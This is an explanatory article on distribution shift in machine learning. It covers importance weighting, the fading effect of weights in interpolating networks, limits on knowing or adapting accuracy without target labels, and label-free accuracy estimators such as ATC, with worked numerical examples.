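Weights matter in Shimodaira's example because a straight line can't follow a cubic curve, so it has to be wrong somewhere. A large neural network can follow almost any curve, and the pretrained networks tested by Jiao and colleagues mostly did better without weights. Weights may therefore be needed only for simple models.

### The case against weights

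If the model family is well specified, weighted and unweighted training approach the same model as the data grow, because with a suitable loss the true relation has the lowest expected loss at every input. The two methods differ only in how precisely they estimate that relation.

For example, let y = βx plus noise with variance σ², and let the model estimate β from n source examples. As in the earlier Gaussian example, source inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and target inputs have mean m and the same variance. Because the estimate of β is imprecise, the squared error on the target is slightly higher than it needs to be. In large samples, this excess is

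- (1 + m²) × σ²/n without weights
- exp(m²) × (1 + 4m²)/(1 + m²) × σ²/n with importance weights

At m = 1 the excess is 2σ²/n without weights and 6.8σ²/n with them. At m = 2 it is 5σ²/n without weights and 186σ²/n with them, so the weighted fit needs 37 times as much data to be as precise. The weighted fit is less precise because it gives almost no weight to points far from the target, which are still informative about β.

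Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend Shimodaira's large-sample result for well-specified families to finite samples and to every possible method. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which for normally distributed noise is the same as least squares. They show that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, its excess risk on the target is at most

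c × Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n

where c is a constant and d is the number of parameters. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices. The first measures how much a source example reveals about each parameter, and the second how much an error in each parameter costs on the target. The trace, Tr, reduces them to one number, which is 1 + m² in the example. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method can have a smaller worst-case error, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The density ratio may be unbounded, as it is in the example.

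The theorem requires more than a flexible model. The true relation must belong to a family with a fixed number of parameters, and the source data must be informative about all of them. The loss must be smooth, and the main version of the theorem also requires the training loss to have only one local minimum. The sample size must exceed a threshold that grows polynomially with d.

Ge and colleagues argue that their result matters in modern practice because large models are expressive enough to be "approximately" well specified. But large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, and their training loss has many minima. The theorem therefore supports leaving out the weights for a well-chosen statistical model, and applies to neural networks only by analogy. Ge and colleagues also prove that weighting is optimal in some misspecified cases if the density ratio is bounded.

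### Flexible but still wrong

Even a very flexible family of models may not contain the true relation. For instance, a family of smooth functions doesn't contain a relation with a sudden jump. Gogolashvili and colleagues study this case for kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves, depending on the kernel.

They prove that the fitted function converges to the member of the family closest to the truth, where the weights determine what "closest" means. Without weights, it is the member with the smallest average squared distance from the truth over source inputs. With importance weights, the average is over target inputs, which is what the user wants. If the family contains the truth, the closest member is the truth itself under any weighting, which is consistent with the case against weights.

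Weighting is still needed if the model family is misspecified and its best member for the source differs from its best member for the target. Gogolashvili and colleagues add that extra flexibility shrinks this problem, because the closest member gets closer to the truth. The result also assumes that a closest member exists. Some families can approximate any function as closely as you like, and if such a family doesn't contain the true function, it has no closest member.

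Limited data can make weights useful even when the family does contain the truth. Training methods usually restrain a flexible model to stop it from fitting noise, and the restrained model can't fit everything. Suppose that 10% of younger patients and 40% of older ones have a disease. A model predicts a separate risk for each group, so it could be exactly right, but training adds a penalty of 0.1 times the squared difference between the two predictions. With the age shares from the screening example, and ignoring sampling noise, the predictions are:

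| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 40% |
| Trained without weights | 12.3% | 30.8% |
| Trained with weights | 16.8% | 37.1% |

Weighting moves most of the error to younger patients, who are a minority at the clinic. The mean squared error of the predicted risks at the clinic falls by about two thirds. With more data, the developers could use a weaker penalty, and weighting would help less.

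### Weights that wear off

Developers often train neural networks with little regularization, until the networks classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still affect the predictions of such networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other, and counted how many test images the network classified as dogs.

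Early in training, the counts followed the weights, but the effect faded, and after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it had disappeared for most weight ratios. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, where each network's label was the majority vote of nine runs. Single runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning.

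Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the training labels at random, to test whether the weights had little effect only because cats and dogs are distinct enough for a perfect classifier to exist. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect of reweighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Reweighting also had some effect in a residual network with batch normalisation, a method of rescaling signals between layers, but lost it when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation.

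The result is only limited evidence against weighting, because the weights' effect took so long to fade. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Someone who stops at the usual time therefore gets a model that the weights have influenced. Byrd and Lipton also did not test covariate shift directly, because they weighted whole classes, which corrects for label shift.

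### Why the weights wear off

The explanation lies in how training behaves on separable data, which the model can classify without mistakes. A classifier with the score θx + b predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. If the label y is 1 or −1, then z = y(θx + b) is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−z)), which is close to exp(−z) when z is large. Once every example is classified correctly, scaling up θ and b together always lowers the loss, so they keep growing during training.

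Suppose there are two training points, a negative one at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1, and the positive one has a weight of 256. For a given slope θ, the loss is roughly

256 × exp(−(θ + b)) + exp(−(θ − b))

This is smallest when b = ½ ln 256 ≈ 2.77, which puts the boundary between the classes at x = −2.77/θ. The boundary is at −0.55 when the slope is 5, well towards the negative point, and at −0.06 when the slope is 50. As the slope grows, the boundary approaches 0, halfway between the points, whatever the weight. This is the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training points.

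Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain simply why weights can't change the limit. Giving a point a weight of 256 is equivalent to including 256 copies of it. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on where the points are, so the copies don't change it.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, calculate how fast this happens for linear classifiers. After t steps of training, the distance from the maximum-margin solution is at most proportional to

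(log n + D + M) / (γ log t)

where γ is the size of the margin, and all weights lie between 1/M and M before normalisation. D measures how much the weights differ from the ones that define the maximum-margin solution, which are concentrated on the points nearest the boundary. The weights therefore affect the speed of convergence but not the limit. The convergence is also very slow, because log t has to double to halve the bound, for example by going from 1,000 steps to a million. If the data are not separable, Xu and colleagues show that the weights do affect the final boundary.

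This also explains the difference between L2 regularisation and dropout. An L2 penalty stops the slope from growing, whereas dropout does not penalise large parameters. If the slope stops at 5 in the example, the boundary stays at −0.55. But the L2 penalty is an awkward remedy, because the position of the boundary then depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the right strength.

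### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues blame the loss function instead of the flexibility of the model. Under an exponential tail, multiplying the loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing z by 5.5, which becomes negligible as z grows. They replace the tail with one that falls more slowly, so that for z above a threshold β the loss is

1 / (z − (β − 1))^α

With α = 1, the boundary in the two-point example approaches −0.73 and stays there however long training continues. It ends up about 6.3 times (the cube root of 256) as far from the positive point as from the negative one.

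Because of the cube root, the weights should probably be larger than usual. Wang and colleagues study a label shift in which one class is τ times as common as the other in the source, and the two are equally common in the target. The ordinary importance weight for the rare class, relative to the common one, is τ. They prove that with a weight of about τ³, the error under the new loss falls to zero as the sample grows, while the maximum-margin classifier is wrong at least an eighth of the time. The proof covers linear classifiers on data with many more dimensions than examples.

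Neural networks trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with a weighted version of the usual loss. The experiments used an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces in which an irrelevant feature was correlated with the label. So weights can be made to work in very flexible models. But the best weight in the theory is not the density ratio, so developers can't use the reweighting identity to choose it and may have to tune it on labelled target data.

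### Estimating weights during training

Good weights are hard to obtain for images in the first place. Estimating them requires a compact description of each image, and the best source of one is a trained network, which is what the weights were supposed to help produce. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, call this a circular dependency. Their solution, dynamic importance weighting, estimates the weights and trains the network in alternation:

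1. Run a small batch of source examples and a small batch of labelled target examples through the current network, and record the loss on each.
2. Use kernel mean matching to choose weights that make the distribution of source losses resemble that of target losses.
3. Update the network with the weighted source losses, then repeat with new batches.

Fang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise in the training set and 1,000 correctly labelled images as the target sample. Kernel mean matching on the raw data reached 44% accuracy. Fixed weights based on the losses of a network trained beforehand reached 76%, and dynamic weights reached 80%.

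The gains were small when only the class proportions changed. In one test on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, some classes had 100 times as many training images as others. Accuracy was 83.5% without weights, 83.3% with the true weights and 84.0% with dynamic weights. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. At a ratio of 200, the accuracies were 79.1%, 80.2% and 81.4%.

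The method may work better on label noise because it can give a mislabelled image a weight close to zero. That nearly removes the image, and removing a point can move the maximum-margin boundary. Xu and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, since it applies only when every weight stays above a positive minimum.

*Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the method faster and extends it to larger datasets. It adjusts the previous weights slightly at each batch instead of solving for new ones. On ImageNet with 40% label noise, the best variant reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 57.7% without weights and 11.6% for training on the 20,000 clean images alone. But both papers' experiments cover only label noise and changes in class proportions. Label noise is close to the opposite of covariate shift, because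 p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not. The methods also need target labels, which developers facing a covariate shift often lack.

### When the target goes beyond the source

Flexibility can't make up for missing overlap. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023), by Fang, Lu and colleagues, illustrates this with a two-by-two grid of squares, where all points in a square have the same label. The 200 training points come from the two left squares, the upper one red and the lower one blue, but the target distribution includes all four.

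If the squares on the right have the same colours as those beside them, a model trained on the left half can extend its horizontal boundary, and weighting works well. If the colours on the right are reversed, the same model gets half of the target wrong, no better than guessing. A neural network can represent either pattern, so the family is well specified in both cases, but the source data are identical and cannot be used to tell which pattern is true. The theorem of Ge and colleagues therefore requires source data that are informative about every parameter.

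Fang and colleagues solve the problem with a few labelled target examples. They use a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that the source inputs occupy, to sort the target examples into those inside the region and those outside. If a share α of the target lies inside, the training objective is

α × (weighted loss on source examples) + (1 − α) × (average loss on target examples outside)

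For whole distributions, this equals the target risk whether or not they overlap. In the grid, one labelled point in each square was enough to learn the reversed pattern. The second term depends entirely on target labels, so the method fills the gap with new information rather than better weights.

### Tests under covariate shift

Few experiments have tested weighted neural networks on covariate shift itself. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weight ratios up to 128 to 1, and found that the effect of weighting disappeared after about 230 epochs. L2 regularisation again restored some of the effect, but didn't help when the training classes were unbalanced.

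Vo then trained networks to tell animals (cats and dogs) from vehicles (cars and trucks), and created a covariate shift by using different proportions of each kind in training and testing. Weighting gave no noticeable gain, but this is not evidence against weighting, because none of the networks had learned anything that carried over to the test images. All of them scored about 50.3%, including one trained on data without any shift. Vo suspects the dataset was unsuitable. Telling animals from vehicles is normally easy for such a network, so there may also have been a fault in the set-up.

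The 2026 experiments by Jiao and colleagues are more informative. Besides working with the blood donor data mentioned earlier, the researchers used networks that were not pretrained to compare three ways of training a predictor on the same learned representation. The table shows each method's accuracy on the target.

| Dataset | No weights | Weights from original inputs | Weights from the representation |
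|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (artificial) | 95.2% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Moons (artificial) | 84.8% | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| Breast cancer | 90.6% | 90.6% | 92.2% |
| Haberman (cancer survival) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Photographs of objects | 66.7% | 67.2% | 68.9% |

Weights computed from the original inputs helped a little on two of these datasets, made no difference on two and hurt performance on one. Weights computed from the representation helped on all five. The medical datasets are small, so gaps of two or three points there are weak evidence, but the gain on the moons dataset is substantial. Weighting helped even though these networks are flexible too, possibly because the representation loses some information about the label, which leaves the final predictor misspecified.

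## When is accuracy on new data impossible to know without labels?

Reweighting gives the right error rate only if p(y|x) is the same in the source and the target. If nobody knows whether it is, two people can reason correctly from the same data and reach very different estimates of the error rate.

Suppose a model predicts whether patients have depression only from whether they sleep badly. In the source data, half of the patients are depressed. Of these, 90% sleep badly, as do 30% of the others. The model predicts depression for everyone who sleeps badly, so it is wrong for 10% of the depressed patients and 30% of the rest, an overall error of 20%. At a new clinic, 84% of patients sleep badly, compared with 60% in the source data, and nobody knows yet who is depressed.

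Perhaps the clinic is near an airport, and bad sleep contributes to depression. The change is then a covariate shift. In the source, 25% of bad sleepers were not depressed and 12.5% of good sleepers were depressed, so the model's error at the clinic is 0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 12.5% = 23%.

Or perhaps depression disturbs people's sleep, and the clinic sees more depressed patients, which would be a label shift. If a share q of patients is depressed, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.84, so q is 90%. The error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%.

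| Per 1,000 patients at the clinic | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep badly, depressed | 630 | 810 |
| Sleep badly, not depressed (mistakes) | 210 | 30 |
| Sleep well, depressed (mistakes) | 20 | 90 |
| Sleep well, not depressed | 140 | 70 |
| Error | 23% | 12% |

Both columns contain 840 bad sleepers and 160 good ones, so the unlabelled data are identical, but the error rises in one column and falls in the other. The best model also differs. Predicting depression for everyone would lower the error to 10% under label shift, where most of the good sleepers are depressed, but raise it to 35% under covariate shift.

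### The identifiability result

A quantity is identifiable if the available information is compatible with only one value of it. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) assume that the source distribution p(x, y) and the target input distribution p(x) are known exactly, with no sampling error. They prove that, without further assumptions, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if these two distributions determine p(y|x) in the target.

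One direction is easy. If only one p(y|x) is possible, the target error is the chance of a mistake at each input, averaged over the target inputs. For the other direction, suppose that two candidates, p and p′, both fit everything known but differ at some inputs that occur in the target. Choose a classifier that predicts 0 wherever p gives a higher chance of y = 1 than p′ does, and predicts 1 wherever p gives a lower chance. At each of these inputs, a mistake is more likely under p than under p′. At all other inputs, the candidates agree. Therefore

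error under p − error under p′ = Σ p_target(x) |p(y=1|x) − p′(y=1|x)| > 0

The classifier has two possible error rates, and we can't tell from the data which is right. In the sleep example, depression is more likely under label shift than under covariate shift for both good and bad sleepers, so this recipe gives a classifier that never predicts depression. Its error rate is 90% under label shift and 65% under covariate shift.

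The proof relies on a classifier chosen for the purpose, and for another model, different relations between inputs and labels can give the same error. If 85% of the clinic's bad sleepers and 65% of its good sleepers were depressed, the original model would be wrong 23% of the time, just as under covariate shift. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works for every model, but a method could still do well on the models and shifts that are common in practice, as some existing estimators do.

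Garg and colleagues also conclude that no single method can work for every kind of shift. In their example, each class's inputs follow a bell curve, and the mix of the two curves changes. Their claim that covariate shift and label shift then imply different errors for every classifier is slightly too strong. If the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier's boundary is midway between the curves, the error is the same as on the source under both assumptions, by symmetry. The conclusion still holds, because it only requires the errors to differ for some classifier, and they usually do.

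To determine p(y|x) on new data without labels, the analyst has to assume something about the shift. Covariate shift with overlap is enough, and so is label shift if the classes' input distributions are distinct enough. *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) shows how to estimate averages over a target population under label shift without any target labels, even when the label is continuous.

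### Why unlabelled data can't test for covariate shift

Suppose a test of the covariate shift assumption uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. These data have the same distribution whether or not p(y|x) changes between source and target. If the test has a 5% chance of rejecting the assumption when it is true, it therefore also has a 5% chance of rejecting it when every target label has been reversed. A larger sample doesn't help, because the inputs contain no information about whether p(y|x) has changed.

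Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift. In the sleep example, the share of bad sleepers under label shift must be between 30%, if nobody is depressed, and 90%, if everyone is. Label shift alone therefore couldn't explain a share of 95%. A share of 84% is compatible with label shift but doesn't confirm it. Unlabelled data can't refute covariate shift in this way, because any distribution of target inputs is compatible with it as long as there is overlap.

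We therefore have to choose between the assumptions based on what we know about causes, and bad sleep can be both a cause and a symptom of depression.

### Impossibility theorems for adaptation

Developers may want to find a good model for the target instead of estimating the accuracy of the one they have. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study an algorithm that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. It succeeds if its target error is close to that of the best model in a given family. They consider three assumptions:

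- The change is a covariate shift.
- The source and target inputs are similar, in that any region where two models in the family disagree has nearly the same probability in both.
- Some model in the family has a low error on both source and target.

Similar inputs and a shared good model are enough together. In *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012), the relevant bound is

target error ≤ source error + A + λ

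where A measures the difference between the input distributions and λ is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any one model in the family achieves. If both are small, ordinary training on the source works, even without covariate shift.

The theorems show that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions, similar inputs or a shared good model, is not enough, whatever algorithm the developers use.

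For the first case, Ben-David and colleagues alternate source and target points along a line, with every source point labeled 0 and every target point labeled 1. The models are thresholds, which predict 1 below some value and 0 above it. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both distributions. With 1,000 points of each kind, any interval's share of the source is within 0.1 percentage points of its share of the target. Each distribution has a threshold that labels it perfectly, but a model trained on the source predicts 0 everywhere and gets every target point wrong. Giving each point a tiny probability in the other distribution restores overlap but hardly helps, because a realistic sample would almost never contain such a point.

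The grid of coloured squares from the previous section is an example of the second case, because one pattern was right everywhere but the source data didn't show which one it was.

Ben-David and colleagues also construct pairs of problems in which reweighting greatly reduces the error in one problem and greatly increases it in the other. Developers can't tell from the data which problem they have.

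Bounded weights don't remove the difficulty. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume covariate shift, weights of at most 2, and a very simple family known to contain a perfect model for the target. For some such families, any algorithm that achieves an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ still needs a total of at least

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × number of possible inputs)

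source and target examples. With ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 25,000 examples for 30 yes/no features and about 830 million for 60. Most of them can be unlabelled, which makes the requirement less severe than it looks.

Assuming that similar inputs usually have similar labels makes a guarantee possible. Ben-David describes an error bound for giving each target input the label of its nearest source example. But part of the bound shrinks as m^(−1/(d + 1)) for m examples with d features, so with 20 features, halving that part takes about two million times as much data.

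Garg and colleagues assume unlimited data in their result on estimation, and the obstacle they identify disappears once covariate shift and overlap hold. Ben-David and colleagues show that adaptation can still fail under these conditions with any sample of realistic size.

Finding the best model for new data can be possible when estimating its accuracy isn't, and vice versa. Suppose the best prediction for each input stays the same but the labels become noisier, so that this prediction is right somewhere between 70% and 90% of the time. Developers who know this already have the best model, but they can't know where in that range its accuracy falls. Conversely, a model that chooses between two labels by tossing a fair coin has an error of 50% on any target distribution, but knowing this doesn't help developers build a better model.

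### Unrecorded variables

One common reason for a change in p(y|x) is that x leaves something out. If u is an unrecorded variable, then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, u) p(u|x), summed over the values of u

Even if p(y|x, u) is the same everywhere, p(y|x) changes when people with the same recorded data tend to have different values of u.

Suppose that 60% of people without a degree and 80% of people with one have jobs, in every state and at every age. Then 64% of people have jobs in a state where 20% have degrees, and 68% have jobs in a state where 40% have degrees. Moving from one state to the other is a covariate shift for a model whose inputs are age and education, but for a model whose only input is age, it is a concept shift, which reweighting by age can't correct.

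The same change in the world can therefore be a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on which columns the developers collected. Collecting another column may restore the covariate shift assumption, but the developers can't tell from the recorded inputs which column is missing.

### Attributing a fall in accuracy

If some target labels are available, developers can estimate how much of a fall in accuracy comes from each cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing source and target on a mix of inputs that are common in both. The density of this shared distribution is proportional to

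p_source(x) p_target(x) / (p_source(x) + p_target(x))

A domain classifier supplies the weights that turn each sample into this mix, and these weights can't become extreme.

In the screening example, the shared mix is 58% younger and 42% older patients. Suppose that p(y|x) has also changed, so the model is now wrong for 25% of the clinic's older patients instead of 20%. The method changes one thing at a time:

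| Mix of patients | Relation between inputs and labels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 8.0% |
| Shared | Source | 11.2% |
| Shared | Clinic | 13.3% |
| Clinic | Clinic | 19.0% |

The first step adds 3.2 percentage points because the shared mix contains more of the patients already hard to diagnose. The change in p(y|x) adds 2.1 points, and the last step adds 5.7 because older patients are rarer in the shared mix than at the clinic. These amounts depend on which shared distribution is used. With the clinic's own mix as the shared distribution, the change in p(y|x) would account for 3.5 points. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) instead uses Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every order in which the changes could happen.

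Cai and colleagues tried their method on US census data, where the task was to predict who has a job, and on satellite images of land use. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost to each cause.

| Experiment | More hard but familiar inputs | Changed p(y\|x) | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Trained only on people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
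| Trained on too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, adversarial training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first experiment, education was deliberately left out of the inputs, and accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia alone raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In the second experiment, reweighting the training data wasn't an option because the source had no older people, but collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. The zero for p(y|x) applies only to people aged 25 or under, since the method can't compare p(y|x) between source and target where their inputs don't overlap. In the third experiment, the loss came mainly from the change in inputs, and reweighting the training data raised target accuracy from 69% to 80%.

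The satellite results show that trying to remove a covariate shift can create a concept shift. Adversarial training learns a representation of the images that makes source and target hard to tell apart. This nearly eliminated the performance drop from changed inputs, but the relation between the representation and the labels now differed between source and target. The total drop was about 7 points with or without adversarial training.

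### How often does the assumption fail?

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this decomposition to tables of US census and traffic data. The paper introduced WhyShift, a collection of real shifts, mostly between states or cities, and examined 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. A change in p(y|x) accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of the pairs according to the results section, though the introduction gives 80%.

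The table shows seven shifts that they examined more closely. The last column is the R² of a straight line fitted to source and target accuracy across many models. An R² of 1 would mean that source accuracy predicts target accuracy perfectly.

| Prediction task | Shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from p(y\|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
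| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

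Liu and colleagues created the last shift by resampling people from California, because so few of their natural shifts were mainly covariate shifts. When p(y|x) changed a lot, the best models on the source were often not the best on the target.

These percentages don't show how often p(y|x) changes in general, because the 169 pairs were selected for their large falls in accuracy. The data also come from only two fields. Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be rarer with images and text, where people usually choose the label by looking at the input, so little is missing from x.

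The suspected missing information in Puerto Rico was whether people spoke English. Adding this feature cut the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. It made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota, so a feature that helps with one shift may not help with another.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in p(y|x) were still the most common kind of shift. Methods designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones, and details such as the type of model mattered more. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) tries to supply some of the missing information by encoding each record with a language model. The language model can also take in background facts about the place. The paper tests 7,650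 shifts between places in three census datasets.

### What a few labels can settle

A small labelled sample is often enough to choose between two explanations. In the sleep example, the explanations differ most in how many of the patients who sleep well are depressed: 12.5% under covariate shift and 56% under label shift. Suppose the clinic assesses 20 of these patients and concludes that there was a label shift if at least seven are depressed, and a covariate shift otherwise. If one of the two explanations is true, this rule picks the wrong one less than 2% of the time.

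Labeling a random sample of target cases gives an estimate of the model's error without any assumption about the kind of shift. If the true error is 23%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 labels and 4 points with 400. Samples of these sizes are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not a small one.

Testing whether p(y|x) has changed anywhere is harder, because an ordinary two-sample test on pairs of inputs and labels would also react to a harmless change in the inputs. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, avoid this by training one model on the source sample and another on the target sample to generate labels for given inputs. They use each model to generate labels for the other sample's inputs, then compare these with the real labels. If p(y|x) is the same, the generated and real labels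 should follow the same distribution. The test requires overlap and enough labels on both sides to train the generators, so it is unsuitable for someone with only 20 labels. Chen and Xia also provide estimators for the size of the covariate shift and of their version of concept shift, and a bound on target error that combines the two.

Labels can also improve the model. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico to the training data from California. This helped more when the records came from a group for which p(y|x) had changed a lot, mainly college-educated people in fields such as business and education, than when they came from the whole population. But they had used a larger labelled sample from Puerto Rico to find this group, so the approach needed more than 250 labels in total.

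If a clinic assesses only the patients its model flags, it gets no labels for the good sleepers, so it can't measure how many cases of depression the model misses.

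## How well do label-free estimates of accuracy work?

Label-free methods estimate a model's accuracy on target data using labelled source data and unlabelled target data. No method can be right for every model and every shift, so researchers test them on datasets whose target labels are known but withheld from the method. They usually measure error as the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

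### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence on the target inputs, where confidence is the probability it assigns to its top answer. The estimate is exactly right if the model is calibrated on the target. For example, the screening model that gave younger patients 95% confidence and older ones 80% has an average confidence of 84.5% at the clinic, which is its true accuracy there. The model that gave everyone 92% was also calibrated on the developers' data, but its estimate at the clinic would still be 92%.

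Developers often correct an overconfident network by temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out source data. That constant may not suit the target data, so average confidence can still be a poor estimate of accuracy there. On satellite images, Garg and colleagues found that average confidence differed from accuracy by 34 points before temperature scaling and by 13 points afterwards.

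Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the change in confidence instead of its level. Their estimate, called difference of confidences, is

target accuracy ≈ source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

Suppose an overconfident screening model gives younger patients 98% confidence and older ones 90%, but is still right for only 95% and 80% of them. Its average confidence falls from 96.4% on the developers' data to 92.4% at the clinic. Subtracting this 4-point drop from the source accuracy of 92% gives an estimate of 88%. This is closer than the average confidence of 92.4% but still above the true accuracy of 84.5%, because confidence differs by only 8 points between the two groups while accuracy differs by 15. Guillory and colleagues also tried using other shifts with known labels to learn the factor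 that converts a drop in confidence into a drop in accuracy, which works only if the new shift resembles the old ones.

### Agreement between two networks

Another approach is to train the same network twice on the same data, with different random starting points, and count how often the two trained networks disagree on target inputs. The disagreement rate estimates the error rate.

The rate at which two training runs agree on unlabeled data matches their accuracy if the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that when a share q of runs gives an input a certain label, that label is right with probability q. Suppose 90% of runs label an image "cat" and 10% label it "dog". Two random runs agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If the networks are calibrated, "cat" is right with probability 90% and "dog" with probability 10%, so one random run is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1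 × 0.1, which is also 82%. But after a shift, two networks often make the same mistake, and the method counts every shared mistake as a correct answer.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts low scores instead of averaging them:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out source data. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Score each source input by the model's confidence, and find the threshold that 10% of the scores fall below. Suppose it is 0.62.
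3. Score the target inputs in the same way. Suppose 27% of them fall below 0.62.
4. Predict an error of 27%, or an accuracy of 73%.

With confidence as the score, only the order of the scores matters, so if the model's confidence were inflated in the same way on both datasets, the threshold would rise too and the estimate would stay the same. Garg and colleagues also tried negative entropy as the score, Σ p log p over the classes, which uses all the class probabilities and is highest when one class has all the probability.

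ATC's estimate can be accurate even though the model gets some inputs below the threshold right and some above it wrong. ATC chooses the threshold so that these two groups are the same size on the source, and its estimate is accurate if they are also the same size on the target. Suppose that 270 of 1,000 target inputs fall below the threshold, and that the model gets 120 of those right and 160 of the inputs above it wrong. ATC then estimates an error of 27%, but the true error is 31%, because the model gets 150 inputs wrong below the threshold and 160 above it.

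Covariate shift alone doesn't ensure that the two groups stay equal in size. Suppose the calibrated screening model's confidence for older patients varies slightly and at random around 80%. ATC has to put 40% of the developers' older patients below the threshold to get 8% of all their patients there. At the clinic, where 70% of patients are older, 28% of all patients fall below the threshold. ATC would therefore predict an error of 28%, when the true error is 15.5%. Average confidence would predict the error exactly.

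Garg and colleagues nevertheless found that ATC did much better in practice. They tested it on corrupted images, newly collected versions of old test sets, artistic renditions, satellite images and product reviews. In their hardest tests, the classes stayed the same but the subtypes within them changed, as if a network had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. The table gives average errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling, with negative entropy as the ATC score.

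| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| New subtypes of objects | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC, introduced in 2022, was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It also did best on new subtypes, but its error there was 18 points, which is too large for most purposes.

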